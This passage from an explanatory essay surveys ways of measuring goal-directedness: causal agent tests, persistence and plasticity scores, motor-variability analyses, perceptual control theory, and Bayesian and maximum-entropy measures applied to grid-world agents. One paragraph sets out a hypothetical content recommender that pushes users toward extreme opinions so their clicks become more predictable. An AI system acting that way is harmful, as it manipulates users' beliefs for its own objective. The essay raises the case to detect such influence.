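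This partly answers Bedau's worry about a term that applies to everything, because a scale can still separate things that all lie on it. Nagel doubted whether a sharp line exists. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he pointed out that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. Okasha adds that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, so the things they call goal-directed may have little in common except that they look purposeful.

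But a scale of robustness doesn't show which part of a system is pursuing the goal. In a heated house, it could be the thermostat, the heater or the whole building. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection to Flint's definition and proposed a causal test meant to identify the agent.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their basic example of something that fails this test is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as any plug could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

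They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The experimenter can change the position of the cheese, the effect of the ice, or both:

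| | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% |

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the variables, which here are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which is the rule or set of odds that determines its value. The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for where the cheese is.
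2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see what responds. The mouse's policy changes when the cheese or the ice does. The ice does not respond to the cheese.
3. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
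4. Check that the mouse was responding because of what its choice would lead to. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop adjusting to the odds for the cheese as well. The choice of direction then counts as a decision, and getting the cheese as the goal it serves.

To apply the test to the ball, we can treat its initial direction as its "choice". Suppose someone reshapes the lower part of the bowl so that the ball will end up somewhere else, but leaves the slope at the release point unchanged. The ball still sets off in the same direction, so it isn't an agent. Tilting the whole bowl would change the ball's initial direction, but only because it would change the slope beneath the ball.

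Kenton and colleagues imagine a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder. A person would usually stop using the heater once they knew what it did, so by this test the person counts as an agent and the thermostat doesn't. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change.

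They reach the same verdict on most reinforcement-learning systems. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process passes the test even though the finished policy fails. They see this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness. The result of testing a finished system can therefore depend on whether training counts as part of the system.

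Animal psychologists have used a similar criterion. According to Okasha, Anthony Dickinson proposed in 2001 that a rat's action is goal-directed only if the rat can learn that food now follows a different action, and only if the action depends on whether the rat still wants the food. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after experimenters have made the food unattractive, the pressing is only a habit. Okasha considers the learning requirement too strict, because an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new links between actions and rewards. The same objection applies to the causal test, which would group such an animal with the thermostat.

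### What the experimenter has to know

The causal test works only if the experimenter knows which variables are mechanisms. Suppose the mouse has learned over hundreds of rounds to head right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single round, the mouse has no chance to find out and still heads right. That move changes only one outcome. To change the mechanism, the experimenter has to change the odds for every round, which the mouse can learn from. An experimenter who mistook the one-off change for a lasting one would wrongly conclude that the mouse wasn't an agent.

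The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If they record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables.

The proof that the procedure gives the right answer depends on strong assumptions. For example, an agent must always make the best choice for its goal and never change its policy without a reason. Real mice and people do not always behave that way. Another assumption is that no two agents have the same goal. If a person and a robot helper shared a goal, the procedure would merge them into a single agent.

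The test can still reveal an influence that a system's designers did not intend. A system that recommends online content might push users towards extreme views, because their clicks would then be easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested preventing this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt later co-wrote, pointed out that such a model usually comes from data on past users. If people's opinions reacted differently to what they saw, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. This was a thought experiment, and carrying it out would mean changing how people react to content, which is hard to do.

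### Pursuit without convergence

A system can also have a goal without converging on an outcome. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. As Lee and McShea explain, this was a problem for theories that define goal-directedness by feedback from the goal, because an object that doesn't exist can't provide feedback. If twenty knights set out to find the Grail, they may end up in twenty different places, and judged by their end points alone, they would look much like coin-tossers.

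In 1984 Douglas Ehring raised a related problem for Nagel's account, which requires a goal-directed system to be able to make the adjustments that would achieve its goal. Someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine cannot make such adjustments, however persistent they are. A goal can also become unachievable, as when a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. Okasha notes that people often change their minds or give up, so a real goal may affect their behaviour only briefly.

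An agent with false beliefs can converge on an outcome it doesn't want. A commenter on Filan's Go example imagined a woman, Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. The people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. An observer who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that she wanted to destroy paintings. The commenter proposed considering every situation in which someone might receive the same evidence, since the button would create paintings in most of them. But this requires estimating how likely each situation is, and Alice's estimates may differ from the observer's.

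The causal test handles some of these cases better than comparing end points does. If Alice learned the truth, she would presumably stop pressing the button, which would reveal what she had wanted. The knights are harder to test because Kenton and colleagues require variables that an experimenter can measure and change, and the Grail doesn't exist, so nobody can move it. But an experimenter could start a rumour that the Grail was in another country and see whether the knights went there.

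## Measurements on bacteria, people and movement

Biologists and movement scientists have largely avoided the question of which systems have goals by starting with a system that almost everyone agrees has one, such as a person reaching for something, and measuring how its behaviour serves that goal. Lee and McShea used this approach to quantify Nagel's two properties, persistence and plasticity.

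### Scores for persistence and plasticity

Persistence measures how much more often a system moves towards its goal than chance would lead us to expect:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so if the system moved at random. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. On an open line, half of all random moves go the right way, so a system that goes the right way 70% of the time has a persistence of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Elsewhere, *R* depends on the surroundings. On a square grid, someone in the same row as the goal can get closer with only one of four possible moves, so *R* is 0.25. In a far corner, every available move leads closer, so *R* is 1 and the score is undefined.

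For plasticity, Lee and McShea could not simply ask whether a system reaches its goal from different starting points, because on an unbounded line or flat surface even a random wanderer will get there eventually. They therefore measured how much longer the journey becomes when it starts further away. If *S* is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance, plasticity is:

Q = 1/S

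If each extra metre of starting distance adds one metre to the path, *Q* is 1. If it adds four metres, *Q* is 0.25.

A system can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who zigzags towards a goal at a shallow angle gets closer with almost every step but walks a very long way, so they have high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly shuffles at random but occasionally dashes straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

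Lee and McShea first applied the scores to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, but the straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, giving about 265,000 moves. In most of the channel, about 52% of the moves were towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of about 0.04.

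To measure plasticity, they drew an imaginary finishing line across the channel and looked only at the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.401, so *Q* was 0.714. With a second line, further up the gradient, the slope was 1.994 and *Q* fell to 0.502.

In the other experiment, a single human subject had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The subject started each run at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved from point to point along the grid lines. The source was in a new place for each of the 40 runs. When the finger was between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65%) brought it closer. Random moves would have done so 38% of the time, so persistence was 0.44. The slope for plasticity was 5.673.

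| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances |
| Plasticity | 0.714 and 0.502 | 0.176 |

The bacteria's much higher plasticity doesn't make them more goal-directed than the person. Lee and McShea warned against comparing the two because the tasks were so different. The person had to search without clues until the finger was close enough to feel the heat, on average about four units from the source. The bacteria were inside the gradient from the start, and those that never reached the line didn't count. The grid also put the person at a disadvantage. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line but takes seven steps to reach, so even someone who knew where it was would usually score below 1.

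Persistence is just as sensitive to the set-up, because it depends on what the observer counts as a move. Suppose a walker takes 101 steps along a line, and each step has a 52% chance of going the right way. The walker's persistence is 0.04 if the observer counts each step as a move. It rises to 0.31 if the observer counts all 101 steps as a single move, because the same walker ends up further in the right direction about 66% of the time.

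Lee and McShea also said that their scores cannot identify a goal-directed system, and proposed no value above which a system counts as one. Like the older definitions, the scores are too broad. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl of syrup gets closer to the bottom with every move and takes the shortest path, so it would score 1 on both measures, well above the person's scores. The card-shuffling toy would also have a persistence of 1 on its way to (4,4), because each of its eight moves brings it closer.

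The toy does so well partly because the persistence score measures only the tendency to move towards the goal from wherever the system is, and doesn't require anyone to disturb it. That is reasonable for bacteria, whose tumbles constantly throw them off course, but it would not reveal that a system was following a memorised route. The scores are more useful for comparing systems that people already agree have goals, such as testing whether a new model of robot vacuum cleaner is more persistent than the last one, or whether people become less persistent when they are tired.

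### Variation that doesn't affect the outcome

People never repeat a movement exactly, even when they get the same result every time. *Affordances for throwing* explains how movement scientists use this variation in the *uncontrolled manifold* method. They divide the variation into a part that leaves the outcome unchanged and a part that alters it. If the first part is larger, the person seems to be keeping the outcome steady while letting the details vary. The manifold is the set of all combinations of movements that produce the same outcome, and it is called "uncontrolled" because the person doesn't need to control which of them occurs.

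Suppose someone tries to produce a total force of 10 newtons by pressing on a sensor with two fingers. They might press with 5 newtons from each finger on one attempt, and with 6 and 4 on the next. On a graph with one finger's force on each axis, each attempt is a point, and all the attempts that total 10 newtons lie on a sloping line. Moving along the line leaves the total unchanged, and moving at right angles to it changes the total.

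If each finger's force has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance along the line is 1 − *r* and the variance across it is 1 + *r*. With a correlation of −0.9, one finger usually presses harder when the other presses more softly:

| | Variance along the line | Variance across the line | Variance of the total force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers compensate (*r* = −0.9) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
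| Fingers vary independently (*r* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each finger is equally unsteady in both cases, but compensation makes the total force a tenth as variable. Real fingers behave similarly. According to Valero Cuevas (2009), there is compelling evidence that the nervous system offsets variation in individual fingers to steady their total force.

*Altered regularity and stability of multi-finger force production* applied the method to five fingers. Their forces can vary in four independent directions without changing the total force, and in one direction that changes it. A fair comparison uses the average variance per direction, since otherwise the variance that leaves the total unchanged would look larger simply because it has more directions.

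An uneven split doesn't prove that anything is compensating. On an old radio with two tuning knobs, a turn of the coarse knob might change the frequency ten times as much as the same turn of the fine knob. Someone who sets the coarse knob carefully and the fine knob carelessly might have a variance of 0.1 on the first and 1.9 on the second. Even if the two settings are independent, the variance that leaves the frequency unchanged is 1.88 and the variance that alters it is 0.12. These figures are almost the same as those for the compensating fingers, but here they arise because the person takes more care with the knob that affects the frequency more, and neither hand is correcting for the other.

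### Shuffling the attempts

A shuffled baseline can distinguish these two cases. The researcher pairs the first finger's force from each attempt with the second finger's force from a different attempt. Each finger keeps the same average and spread, but any coordination between them disappears. For the compensating fingers, the variance of the total rises from 0.2 to about 2. For the radio, shuffling makes no systematic difference, because the two settings were never coordinated.

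*A formal and data-based comparison of measures of motor-equivalent covariation* (Verrel, 2011) compares shuffling with the uncontrolled manifold method, using data from people pointing by hand. The two methods' measures of coordination correlated above 0.7 but were not interchangeable. One reason is that variation collects in the parts that have little influence on the outcome, as in the radio example.

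In *Consistent Hand Dynamics Are Achieved by Controlling Variabilities Among Joint Movements*, Matsuo, Jinji and colleagues (2020) used shuffling to study 12 semi-professional baseball pitchers. Each pitcher threw at least 30 fastballs at a target 29 cm wide and about 20 metres away, and the researchers analysed the ten fastest that hit it. They measured the angles of the joints from the ankle to the wrist at release. Then they built artificial throws by combining, say, the knee angle from one throw with the elbow angle from another, and calculated which way the hand would have pointed and moved.

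In the real throws, the position of the hand at release varied by only about 1.6 cm, although the bend of the knee varied by 5.5 degrees. All four measures of the hand's orientation and direction varied less in the real throws than in the shuffled ones, and the test statistics imply that this was true of every pitcher. When the researchers kept the joints of the leg together and shuffled the rest, all four measures varied less than with full shuffling, whereas keeping the joints of the arm together reduced the variation in only two.

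It isn't clear how the pitchers achieved this coordination. The arm's final acceleration lasts about 0.03 seconds, which is too short for a pitcher to sense an error and correct it. The leg has longer, about 0.15 seconds between the front foot landing and the release of the ball. Matsuo and colleagues noted that the coordination might also come from muscles that cross two joints, or from the forces that moving body parts exert on each other. Shuffling can show that errors cancel out, but not whether the person is responding to them.

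The choice of throws is a bigger problem. Matsuo and colleagues acknowledged that successful pitches don't represent all pitches, and selecting them can create the appearance of compensation. Suppose two fingers press independently, with forces that follow a bell curve, and a researcher keeps only the one-third of attempts whose total force is closest to the target. The correlation between the fingers in those attempts is about −0.89, because an attempt in which one finger pressed too hard is kept only if the other pressed too softly. Selection may therefore explain part of the pitchers' results, and an analysis of every throw would be more convincing.

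Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, avoided this problem by recording continuous walks on a treadmill. People on a treadmill don't have to keep a steady speed. They only have to stay on the belt, so they can make up for a few slow strides later. The researchers suspected that people nevertheless try to match the belt's speed on every stride. If so, a stride that takes 5% longer than usual should also cover about 5% more ground.

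Volunteers walked on a treadmill at five speeds, from 80% to 120% of the speed they preferred. Their strides varied far more in ways that left speed unchanged than in ways that altered it. For each real walk, the researchers made 20 artificial ones by shuffling the lengths and durations of the strides separately, keeping only sequences that stayed on the belt. In these artificial walks, the two kinds of variation were about equal. People could therefore have stayed on the treadmill without regulating their speed so closely.

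Another set of artificial walks showed why shuffling must be done with care. These walks kept the relationship between stride length and stride time but had no mechanism for correcting speed. They still had much more variation that left speed unchanged than variation that altered it. Longer steps might take longer because of how legs work, so this imbalance can appear without any attempt to control speed.

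The order of the strides provided better evidence. When a stride was too fast or too slow, people tended to correct the error on the very next stride, and even overcorrected slightly. When a stride was unusually long in both distance and time, so that its speed was right, they let the difference continue over several strides. This supports the idea that they were trying to maintain their speed. Dingwell and colleagues also considered whether people were trying to stay at one spot on the belt, but people drifted forwards and backwards for many strides at a time, which suggests that they were not.

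### Disturbing the outcome on purpose

Natural variation is often too small or too tangled to show what a person is trying to keep steady. William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour called perceptual control theory, proposed disturbing the suspected outcome directly. This is the *test for the controlled variable*, and *To Mix or Not To Mix?* sets out the procedure:

1. Guess which variable the person is controlling.
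2. Apply disturbances that would change it if the person did nothing.
3. See whether the person's actions cancel the effect.
4. If they don't, reject the guess and try another variable.

In Powers's theory, people act to keep what they perceive close to a *reference*, the state they want to perceive. For example, someone taking a shower turns the tap whenever the water feels too hot or too cold. If someone else in the house runs the hot water, the person showering turns the tap a lot, and the shower's temperature stays almost the same.

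Powers demonstrated the idea with two rubber bands joined by a knot. A volunteer and a demonstrator each hold a pen through one of the bands and draw on a whiteboard as they move. The volunteer has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot, so whenever the demonstrator moves one way, the volunteer has to move about as far the opposite way. This resembles the two-finger task, except that the experimenter controls one of the fingers. That is a considerable advantage, because the experimenter knows that the demonstrator's movements were not a response to the volunteer's errors.

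Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a 32-second video of this task and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. None of the roughly 100 visitors to a university open day gave the right answer. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, and one suggested two kangaroos boxing. In an online survey, 26 of 203 people (13%) who had not seen the demonstration before got it right. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, as five of 40 were right, compared with four of 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen.

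A simple computer model reproduced the volunteer's movements much better. It received the demonstrator's pen movements and repeatedly adjusted its own pen to reduce the distance between the knot and a reference position. How well such a model works depends on its *gain*, the size of its response to a given error. For example, if a movement by the demonstrator would shift the knot 10 cm if the model's pen stayed still, a model with a gain of 9 eventually cancels 9 cm of that shift and leaves an error of 1 cm. The model accounted for 97% of the variance in the volunteer's pen movements and traced almost the same "kangaroos" without a picture to draw.

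The model fitted best when its reference was slightly to one side of the dot, an offset that wasn't in the instructions. This reduced its typical error from 7% to 3% of the range. Willett and colleagues attributed the offset to the volunteer's viewing angle. From that angle, the knot looked as if it was over the dot when it was actually a little way off, so the volunteer was controlling the apparent distance between them.

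The model's success does not rule out every other goal. Many viewers thought the volunteer was trying to do the opposite of the demonstrator, and with matching rubber bands, that goal would produce nearly the same movements. Willett and colleagues called the mirroring a side effect because their model could not use the demonstrator's pen as something to imitate. But this shows only that mirroring can arise without being the goal. They knew the volunteer's real goal from the instructions.

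Using bands of different stiffness could distinguish the two explanations, much as Heider's move to point *d* did. If the volunteer's band were half as stiff as the demonstrator's, the volunteer would have to move about twice as far as the demonstrator to keep the knot still. A volunteer who was only mirroring the demonstrator's pen would move just as far as the demonstrator, and the knot would move.

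Passive resistance can also look like control. If a stiff spring attached the knot to the whiteboard, the knot would barely move when the demonstrator pulled, even if nobody did anything to hold it there. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* describes a fuller version of the test, in which the experimenter also works out what the person can perceive and how they can affect it. Blindfolding the volunteer should make them lose control of the knot, but a spring would still hold it in place.

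A person can control a variable without intending to. One case is the knee-jerk reflex, which Nagel used as an example. According to *Living Control Systems*, the doctor's hammer stretches a muscle in the thigh, and the leg kicks because the muscle resists the stretch. On this account, the reflex controls the length of the muscle, although the patient isn't trying to control it and may not know that it is happening. The reflex therefore looks like a fixed response if the observer records the kick, but like control if they record the stretch.

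### What the measurements require

All these methods require the researcher to specify an outcome to examine. Lee and McShea had to know where the heat source was to tell whether a move brought the finger closer. The uncontrolled manifold method also requires a formula that links each part of the movement to the outcome. This formula is easy to write for two fingers, but for a pitcher it requires a detailed model of the body. With the test for the controlled variable, a researcher can try one guess after another, but still has to come up with the guesses.

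The scores also need many runs that differ in the right ways. If every journey starts at the same distance from the goal, plasticity is undefined because there is no slope to calculate.

The system must stay the same throughout, or the runs will not be comparable. Suppose that halfway through the finger experiment, the person starts aiming for 14 newtons instead of 10, with each finger supplying half of the increase. If the researcher doesn't notice and analyses all the attempts together, the variance that changes the total rises from 0.1 to 2.1, while the variance that leaves it unchanged stays at 1.9. The compensation then seems to have vanished, although the fingers worked together just as well before and after the change.

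These last two requirements conflict when the subjects are people, who may tire, learn or lose interest over a long series of attempts. Matsuo and colleagues limited the number of pitches to keep pitch quality high and avoid injuries. A computer program with a frozen policy can repeat a task thousands of times without these problems. But researchers still have to decide which outcomes count as the same, as they do when scoring language-model agents for consistency.

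## Comparing a goal explanation with other explanations of behaviour

The scores for bacteria, fingers and pitchers all depend on a goal that the researcher has already picked. Another approach is to ask whether assuming a goal predicts what the system will do better than an explanation without one. The ball in the bowl is much easier to judge this way. Gravity and the shape of the bowl predict every point on the ball's path, whereas "it wants to reach the bottom" predicts only the last one.

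### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, so almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

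Dennett claimed that if this strategy predicts a system "reliably and voluminously", then the system really does have beliefs and desires. Whether the strategy works is a matter of fact. Many people use astrology to predict one another's behaviour, for example, but it doesn't work, so there are no "astrological systems". However, an observer can find out whether a system has beliefs only by using the strategy and seeing how well it predicts the system.

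This idea also explains why an outcome can be easier to predict than a route. *True Believers* opens with an old story about a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death was expecting to meet him that night. Fatalists believe that some events will happen whatever anyone does to avoid them. Dennett calls fatalists wrong but "almost right", in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. Beliefs and desires do produce patterns that survive many physical disturbances. An observer who could track people's every movement, but didn't know what they wanted, would find it miraculous when a prediction based on their wants came true.

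Dennett applied the strategy not only to people and chess computers but also to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and an electrician once told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". This seems too broad in the same way as Nagel's definition. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers all these episodes and nothing else. The episodes share a goal, so mentioning it adds information missing from the chemical explanations. A thermostat closes its switch whenever its sensor is too cold, and this one mechanism covers everything it does, so saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees adds very little.

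### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an "agent" description gives a function that the system is trying to maximise. Any system can be described both ways, so the calculation weighs how well each description explains the system's behaviour against how complicated the description is.

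They gave three informal examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, includes a network that picks good moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

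The calculation itself uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an explanation according to how well it predicted the evidence. Orseau and colleagues gave the two kinds of description a probability of one half each before seeing any behaviour. The probability that the system is an agent is then:

P(agent | path) = A/(A + D)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed path under the agent descriptions taken together, and *D* is its probability under the device descriptions taken together.

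They tried this on a triangle moving around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons in it. A device chooses each move based only on the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion different rules. The calculation starts with all four moves equally likely in each situation and updates these probabilities as the triangle moves. If the triangle has been in a situation ten times and made the same move each time, the predicted chance that it will make that move the next time is 11/14, or 79%.

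An agent is trying to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon has a starting probability of one quarter of being its goal. The agent usually takes the best step towards its balloon, but it makes mistakes at an unknown rate. If all ten of its steps so far have been good, the predicted chance that the next one will be good is 11/12, or 92%. If several steps are equally good, they share this probability equally.

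The results below are in *nats*, which are like bits but based on the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A path's "surprise" under a description is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the path's probability under that description. Lower surprise is better, and each nat less means the path is about 2.7 times as likely under the description.

| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
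|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | About 4 in a billion |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 99.999% |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Headed for magenta, then for green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 100% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

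The third path shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the blue balloon was so hard to reach that the simple devices predicted the path even less well than the goal explanation did. A goal explanation does best when the same local situation requires different moves in different places, because a simple device has to react to an empty cell in much the same way wherever the cell is.

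The result depends heavily on which explanations are compared. The score for the fifth path comes from a version of the calculation that lets agents change their minds. Without this, the agent descriptions had a surprise of 92.1, so the path would have been attributed to a device. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device only because the calculation compared just two explanations, both of them poor. If each move had a one-in-four chance, the surprise would be 138.6, lower than for either of them.

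The card-shuffling toy is also missing from the list. Its undisturbed walks match the woman's, so no calculation based on those walks alone could distinguish the two. If the only devices considered are ones that react to the cell in front of them, both the toy and the woman may be classified as agents.

Orseau and colleagues also described an ideal version that avoids picking devices by hand. It includes every rule that a computer program could follow and halves a rule's starting weight for each extra bit in the program. But a program can also work out the best action for a goal, so the devices would then include all the agents, each with some extra code. The length of that extra code would limit how far the evidence could favour the agent descriptions, however long the observer watched. Penalising slow programs would raise this limit, since working out the best action takes time, but it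 might also make everything look like an agent. They suggested correcting for this with a heavier penalty for complicated goals. Even in the ideal version, then, the observer must decide how heavily to penalise each kind of explanation.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal explanation with random choice alone, instead of with the long list of devices. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a utility function predicts a policy's choices than chance does.

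A utility function doesn't predict anything until we also know how good the system is at maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues didn't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they considered every level of success that is possible. For each level, they took the policy that achieves it on average but is otherwise as random as possible. This policy assumes nothing about the system apart from its success rate. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the real behaviour best:

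MEG = average total of [ln *p*(choice) − ln(1/number of options)]

The total covers all the decisions in a run, and *p*(choice) is the probability that the best-fitting policy assigned to the choice the system made.

In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that goes either way equally often scores 0.

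A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense if the score is meant to show that the mouse's results are not accidental, but it is confusing as a measure of wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues noted that the score could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than chance, but they kept the simpler version.

When there are many decisions, the calculation works like this:

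1. Guess how consistently the system picks better actions over worse ones. A single number, β, represents this. At zero the choices are random, and higher values mean greater consistency.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find how much each action is worth to an agent with that β, and so how often it would take each one.
3. Compare the average utility that this imaginary agent achieves with what the real system achieves. If the real system does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower it.
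4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate how well the imaginary agent predicts the real choices.

If the researcher doesn't know the utility function, they can use a neural network to represent it. The procedure then adjusts the network and β together to find the function that best predicts the system's behaviour. The search can get stuck on a mediocre function, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the true score.

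MEG is more flexible than the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which gives only a yes or no and requires someone to label the mechanisms. The two methods can also give different results. A thermostat fails the causal test, but it would have a high MEG because, under normal conditions, the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts its switching very well.

### Results on the edge of a cliff

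MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The agent receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random instead of taking the best action:

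| How often the agent acted at random | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for the actual reward | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| MEG for the best utility function found | 26.1 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both scores fell almost to zero as the policy became more random. The large gap between the rows is harder to interpret. With 10% random actions, the reward predicted the agent's choices barely better than chance, although some other utility function predicted them well. This is probably because a single slip beside a cliff loses a lot of reward. The agent's average reward was therefore poor, and MEG compared it with an imaginary agent that scored just as poorly by making errors everywhere. The low score reflects a bad match with this model of error, and doesn't mean that the agent had mostly stopped heading for the goal.

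The second experiment used the best possible policy each time but made the goal larger, and so easier to reach:

| Number of squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for the actual reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG for the best utility function found | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell by about half as the goal grew, although it rose slightly at the last step. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get the reward. The score for the utility function found by the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. The search can miss good candidates, since with one goal square it found a function that scored 34.3, while the actual reward scored 37.8.

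### No credit for taking different routes

The eight-step walk to (4,4) shows how MEG treats variety in paths. Suppose the utility is 1 for ending at (4,4) and 0 otherwise. The most random policy that always ends there gives each of the 70 possible paths a probability of 1/70. Choosing each step by coin toss gives each path a probability of 1/256. The woman therefore scores ln(256/70), or about 1.30 nats, which equals the 1.87 bits she scored on Yudkowsky's measure.

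A woman who takes the same route every day also scores 1.30 nats, because the model gives her route a probability of 1/70 as well. The toy gets the same score too. Every policy that always arrives gets the same MEG score, whether or not its paths vary, because MEG measures only how much better than chance the policy does.

If the researcher leaves the utility function open, varying the route can even lower the score. Suppose the candidates include functions that reward passing through particular corners. For the woman who repeats one route, a function that rewards every corner along it makes that route the single best one, so her score rises to 8 × ln 2, or 5.55 nats, the maximum for eight choices between two options. The woman who varies her route can score at most 1.30 nats, because even a perfect description of her habits gives each of her paths only a 1 in 70 chance. The woman who repeats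 her route would therefore look over four times as goal-directed.

Disturbing the walks would separate the woman from the toy, which always misses after a wrong step. But always missing also differs from chance, so the usual version of MEG would give the toy a positive score for missing, and an experimenter would need the version with the minus sign. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that applying MEG to disturbed conditions might help separate true goals from ones that fit only by coincidence, and left this to future work.

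### Which variables and which goal

MEG depends strongly on what the researcher measures. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warned against scoring a language model on the text it produces, since some utility function would reward exactly what it wrote and the score would be uninformative. They avoided this problem in CliffWorld by allowing only utility functions over the agent's position.

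A researcher who leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on may get a misleadingly low MEG score. A low score therefore shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

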